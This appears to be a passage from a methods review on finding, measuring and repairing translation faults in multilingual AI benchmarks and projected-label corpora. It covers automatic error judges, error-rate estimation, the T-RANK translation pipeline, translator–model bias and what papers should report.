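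Readers checking a benchmark can limit themselves to whether a fault changes the right answer or makes it impossible to find. They should first answer the translated item without seeing the key, then compare the item with the English. Solving the Danish problem in kilometres would show that its key is outdated, which a fluency rating alone would not show.

Reading every item closely is expensive. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) estimate that having one expert annotate 10,000 translated texts in detail would take about $48,900 and 3,500 hours, or 21 minutes per text. At that rate, 400 items would cost about $2,000. Judging whether a short exam question is still valid after translation should take much less time.

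### How well do automatic judges find errors?

Researchers compare the spans of text that an automatic judge marks as wrong with those a person marks. Thellmann and colleagues did this for 225 EU20 items that professional translators had annotated in nine languages. They counted a span as found if the overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter of the two spans.

| Judge | Share of human-marked errors found | F1 |
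|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .44 | .55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | .32 | .28 |
| Mistral Large | .17 | .23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .09 | .15 |
| Llama 4 | .08 | .13 |

These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of GPT-5.2's marks matched a human mark, compared with about a quarter of xCOMET-XXL's. But GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the errors, and its F1 ranged from .34 to .78 depending on the language. Each language had only 25 items, and only one person annotated them, so it is unknown how closely a second annotator would have agreed.

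Some of the mismatches concern only where an error begins and ends. The team also tested three of the judges on sentences with a planted error. For errors of meaning, Mistral Large had an F1 of .34 when its span had to match exactly and .60 when it could include up to three extra tokens (words or word pieces) on either side. Someone repairing the whole item can ignore such differences.

Newer automatic judges do better. Popov and colleagues had three experts annotate each of 600 English–Russian translations, then scored the third expert and the automatic judges against the other two experts' annotations. They also had Claude Opus 4.6 merge three judges' reports into one.

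| Annotator | Errors found | Marks that matched | F1 | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8% | 46.9% | 47.3 | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 51.2% | 47.9 | 67.8% |
| The three judges merged | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1 | 82.0% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 36.4% | 24.3 | 33.5% |

The merged judge therefore agreed with the two reference experts more than the third expert did. It cost about $1,700 per 10,000 texts, compared with $85 for GPT-5.4 alone. The F1 scores are not comparable with those for EU20 because the languages, texts and matching rules differ.

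The examples in the prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.2's F1 was 39.3 without examples. It fell to about 37 with examples from ordinary WMT annotations and rose to 44.8 with two examples that several experts had annotated together, chosen to cover many kinds of error.

The merged judge looked much worse on English–Italian and English–Chinese, where only about 10% of its marks matched a human mark. But only 18–20% of a second human annotator's marks did, and the annotators of those texts marked few errors. Some of the judge's apparent false alarms were probably real errors that the annotators had missed.

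Almaghout and colleagues found that several cheaper models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, with an F1 of .39 to .44 compared with .51. None of the four models matched any of the passages that people had marked as untranslated, and three were poor at spotting omissions. Simple programs can find some of these errors by searching for English words and unusually short translations, though they will also flag names and loanwords. At least 80% of the text positions the models gave were wrong, so a program should locate each error by searching for the words the model quoted.

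#### From flags to an error rate

To estimate a test's error rate, researchers can have native speakers check a random sample of the items a judge flags and another of the items it doesn't. Suppose a judge flags 3,000 of a test's 10,000 items, and the native speakers find faults in half of the first sample and 7% of the second. The test then contains about 1,500 + 490, or 1,990, faulty items. Its error rate is about 20%, although the judge flagged 30% of the items.

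WMT26 introduced a task in which programs decide whether a translation is free of errors. The organisers score it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

With "faulty" as the positive answer, *TP* is the number of faulty items the program flags, *FN* is the number of faulty items it misses, *FP* is the number of sound items it flags, and *TN* is the number of sound items it leaves unflagged. In the example, the MCC is about 0.49. If 90% of translations were faulty, a program that always answered "faulty" would be right 90% of the time, but its MCC would count as 0.

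#### A check for lost negation

Wang and Hu (2026), in *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, describe a test that needs no judge. They reversed the meaning of short English statements, for example by removing the "not" from "refrigerator does not cause ham_to_cook", and translated both versions. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong. In Swahili, three translation models produced between 63 and 113 identical pairs out of 710, while in Spanish they produced at most five.

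Wang and Hu then used the identical pairs to test automatic quality checks. Of the 113 identical pairs from one Swahili translator, the similarity program LaBSE accepted both members of 78. A check that translated the Swahili back into English and compared the meaning accepted both members of only three. Similarity scores are therefore a poor safeguard against lost negation, at least in Swahili.

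The rate of 113 in 710 probably doesn't apply to ordinary test items, because many of the statements contained artificial terms such as "ham_to_cook" and the translators saw each statement without its context. Two different translations can also both be wrong, so passing this check is only weak evidence that a translation is correct.

### Comparing with English and native results

Items that several strong models solve in English but fail in translation are good candidates for human review. In the Spanish MMLU study by Plaza and colleagues, experts found translation faults in 59 of 69 such questions. That proportion isn't an error rate for the whole test, because the method selects questions that models failed in translation. Weak models are less useful because they fail many well-translated items through poor command of the language.

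A translated item may also be faulty if models solve it but fail the English original. The translation may contain a clue to the answer, such as a Ukrainian verb ending that agrees with only one of two candidate nouns.

In XNLI, correct translations lost words that two sentences had shared, and reading items one by one would not reveal this. Comparing results with a native test can reveal such effects only if they are large. For example, a score of 60% on 200 native questions has a margin of error of about 7 points. The native questions should also cover similar subjects, or the comparison will mix the effects of translation with differences in subject knowledge.

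### Repairing items

Thellmann and colleagues repaired EU20 by retranslating only the defective fields. They kept each item's link to its English original and logged every edit. Their program joins the parts of an item with markers that DeepL ignores, then uses the markers to split the translation back into those parts. For HellaSwag, it can also put the start of the passage before each ending so that DeepL receives a whole sentence.

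Automatic correction is less reliable when the fault is in the wording. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems struggled to make minimal edits even when given information about translation quality. Human editors should see the whole item, including all the options, and check that it still has exactly one right answer.

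Automatic suggestions can help annotators find errors. In an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, cited by Almaghout and colleagues, annotators marked 1.6 errors per passage with AI assistance and 0.5 without it. Some of the extra marks could be suggestions that annotators accepted too readily, so readers who have not seen the suggestions should still check a random sample.

Replacing foreign names, laws or units can make a question more natural, but it can also change the answer. Editors should solve each adapted arithmetic problem again and correct the answer key if the answer has changed. They should not alter facts, since changing Louis Pasteur's surname makes a science question false. An adapted question no longer matches the English one exactly, so researchers should group its results separately when they compare languages.

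Test makers should remove any item they cannot repair, whether or not models answer it correctly. Suppose a test has 800 sound items and 200 faulty ones, and a model solves 560 of the sound items and 100 of the faulty ones. Its score is 66%. Removing all the faulty items would raise the score to 70%, the model's accuracy on the sound items. Removing only the 100 faulty items that the model failed would raise it to 73.3%.

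Researchers comparing languages should remove the same items from every version of the test, including the English one. This can remove a larger share of the test than is faulty in any one language. Only about 0.5% of EU20's translated HellaSwag items lacked text, but dropping every item with a gap in any language would remove 3.3% of the test.

### The "Recovered in Translation" pipeline

Yukhymenko and colleagues built an automatic pipeline that translates a question and its options together. Their ranking method, T-RANK, has four steps:

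1. A language model produces several translations of the item, typically five, by random variation or from differently worded prompts.
2. A judge model ranks all the candidates several times. Their order rotates, so each candidate appears once in every position. With three candidates, the orders could be ABC, CAB and BCA.
3. A program averages each candidate's ranks and selects the best one.
4. The judge sees all the candidates again and corrects the selected translation.

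With five candidates, this takes 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 model calls. The rotation is needed because judges favour certain positions. For Ukrainian MMLU, the candidate in second position had an average rank of 2.06, while the one in fifth position had 3.93. Rotation cancels this preference if it is the same in every round, but rankings that depend so much on position carry less information about quality.

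Universal Self-Improvement (USI) prompts a model to combine the best parts of the candidates into one translation, which takes six calls instead of 11. On short English–Ukrainian texts, the two methods performed about equally well. Simply asking a model to check its own translation did not help, and it lowered the quality score on one of two test collections from 0.827 to 0.821.

The team translated MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande into Ukrainian, Romanian, Slovak, Lithuanian, Estonian, Bulgarian, Turkish and Greek. They then tested four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on the new translations and on existing ones.

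| Test | Average gain over existing translations | Languages compared |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 3.42 points | 8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.35 points | 4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.63 points | 4 |
| MMLU | 0.94 points | 7 |

The ranking method cannot have caused most of these gains, because the team used it only for MMLU in Ukrainian, Slovak, Romanian and Bulgarian, and used USI for all the other translations. Translating questions and options together, using newer models and combining candidates could each have contributed.

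Yukhymenko and colleagues treat the higher scores as evidence of better translations. The Romanian WinoGrande results support this, since Llama 3.1 8B rose from 52.1%, barely above guessing, to 61.6%. But a better translation can also lower a score. The new Ukrainian version hides the noun's gender by listing all the possible verb endings, as in "бу(-в/-ла/-ло/-ли)". Gemma 3 12B fell from 61.9% to 58.0% on it, possibly because the change removed a clue to the answer.

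In Bulgarian, all four models scored lower on the automatically translated WinoGrande than on an older version made with professional translators, by an average of 2.5 points. The researchers conclude that some languages and tests still need human work. But on ARC and HellaSwag, the automatic Bulgarian versions gave higher scores than the older ones.

### When a tested model also translates or judges

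A model may process its own translations more easily than another system's. It could also misread an English word, mistranslate it and then repeat the error when answering. If the model also selects which items to repair or remove, it may leave in errors it doesn't detect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to first place on the repaired MGSM problems, which it had retranslated. The rise could be due to chance or better translations, but an advantage on its own wording is also hard to rule out.

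The WinoGrande results allow a rough check of whether a machine-translated test favours models related to the translator. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the test into seven of the eight languages, and two of the tested models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, also come from Google. These two models scored 5.2 and 5.5 points higher on Gemini's translations than on MuBench's translations into the same seven languages. Llama 3.1 8B also gained 5.5 points, while Qwen3 8B gained 1.8. Google's models had no clear advantage, although a test of Gemini itself could give a different result.

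The simplest safeguard is to use a translator and a judge from developers whose models are not being ranked. *Recovered in Translation* followed part of this rule for MMLU, using GPT-4o-mini to translate and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge. A separate error detector is not necessarily independent. The one in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) is built on Gemma 3, so it may share weaknesses with other Gemma models.

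When every strong translation model is also being evaluated, researchers can translate a sample with two of them and test all the models on both versions. If each translator does unusually well on its own version, the ranking is not reliable.

### Checking projected labels

For projected corpora, people can correct the word alignment, the labels or both. In *The Effect of Alignment Correction on Cross-Lingual Annotation Projection*, Behzad, Ebner and colleagues (2023) tried to save work by checking only the phrases that two automatic alignment methods had placed differently. They tested this on names in Chinese and on events and their participants in Farsi.

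For Chinese, existing manual alignments were used instead of new corrections, and the test labels were gold-standard. The table shows F1 scores for name taggers trained in different ways.

| Training data | F1 on the gold Chinese test |
|---|---|
| English only | 17.6 |
| Labels projected with automatic alignments | 44.0 |
| Alignments corrected where the methods disagreed | 56.0 |
| Labels projected with hand-made alignments throughout | 58.9 |
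| Gold Chinese labels | 74.7 |

The two methods disagreed on 39% of the names, and correcting those cases gained 12.0 of the 14.9 points that hand-made alignments could add. This somewhat overstates how much manual work is saved, because the researchers replaced the whole alignment of any sentence that contained a disputed name. Even with hand-made alignments, the tagger scored 15.8 points below the one trained on gold labels. The test had only 189 sentences, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

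For Farsi, annotators spent about 16 hours realigning 2,464 disputed phrases and confirmed the original alignment for 73% of them. After the corrections, F1 rose only from 40.1 to 40.7. Behzad and colleagues suspect that the test hid some of the improvement, because its labels were also projected and had been only partly corrected in the same way. The gain was probably also small because the corrections changed only about 13% of all the phrases.

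Checking disagreements misses errors that both alignment methods make, as well as wrong English labels. People who know the labelling rules for the language should therefore check the test labels directly. Some of them should label a random sample without seeing the projected labels, so that those labels don't influence them. The F1 between their labels and the projected ones shows how far the test can be trusted, as it did for Tagalog names in WikiANN.

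The test labels should also be independent of the training pipeline, or systems will gain points by repeating its mistakes. When hand-labelling the whole test is impossible, using a different source language and different tools would reduce shared errors. It would not remove errors caused by differences between English-like grammar and the target language, so a small hand-labelled test is better than a large projected one for comparing two similar systems.

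### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a score on a translated test only if they know how the test was made and checked, and a label such as "human-translated" does not give enough detail. The table shows an invented example of a useful report for a Slovak test.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and version | English MMLU test set, 14,042 items; Slovak version 1.2 |
| Translator and date | exact model version, March 2026; question and options together |
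| Human checking | two native speakers read 400 random items (2.8%) beside the English |
| Error rate | 36 of 400 items had a fault that could change the answer: 9% (95% interval 6–12%) |
| Automatic checking | judge model and prompt; 1,100 items flagged |
| Overlap with tested models | neither the translator nor the judge comes from a tested model's developer |
| Scores on all items | model A 71.2%, model B 70.9% |
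| Scores without flagged items | model A 73.0%, model B 73.4% |

In this example, model A scores higher on the full test, but model B scores higher when the flagged items are removed, so the paper should not name a winner. If one model led by 10 points in both rows, the faulty items would matter much less.

The version number matters because Thellmann and colleagues have released a corrected EU20, but the older files are still in use. A paper on a projected corpus should also name the source language, tagger and alignment program, and state whether the test labels are gold or silver. If items were selected by an automatic quality score, the paper should explain how the threshold was chosen. WMT26 uses a threshold of 85 out of 100 for its own human ratings, but the organisers warn against applying it to scores from other sources without checking it first.
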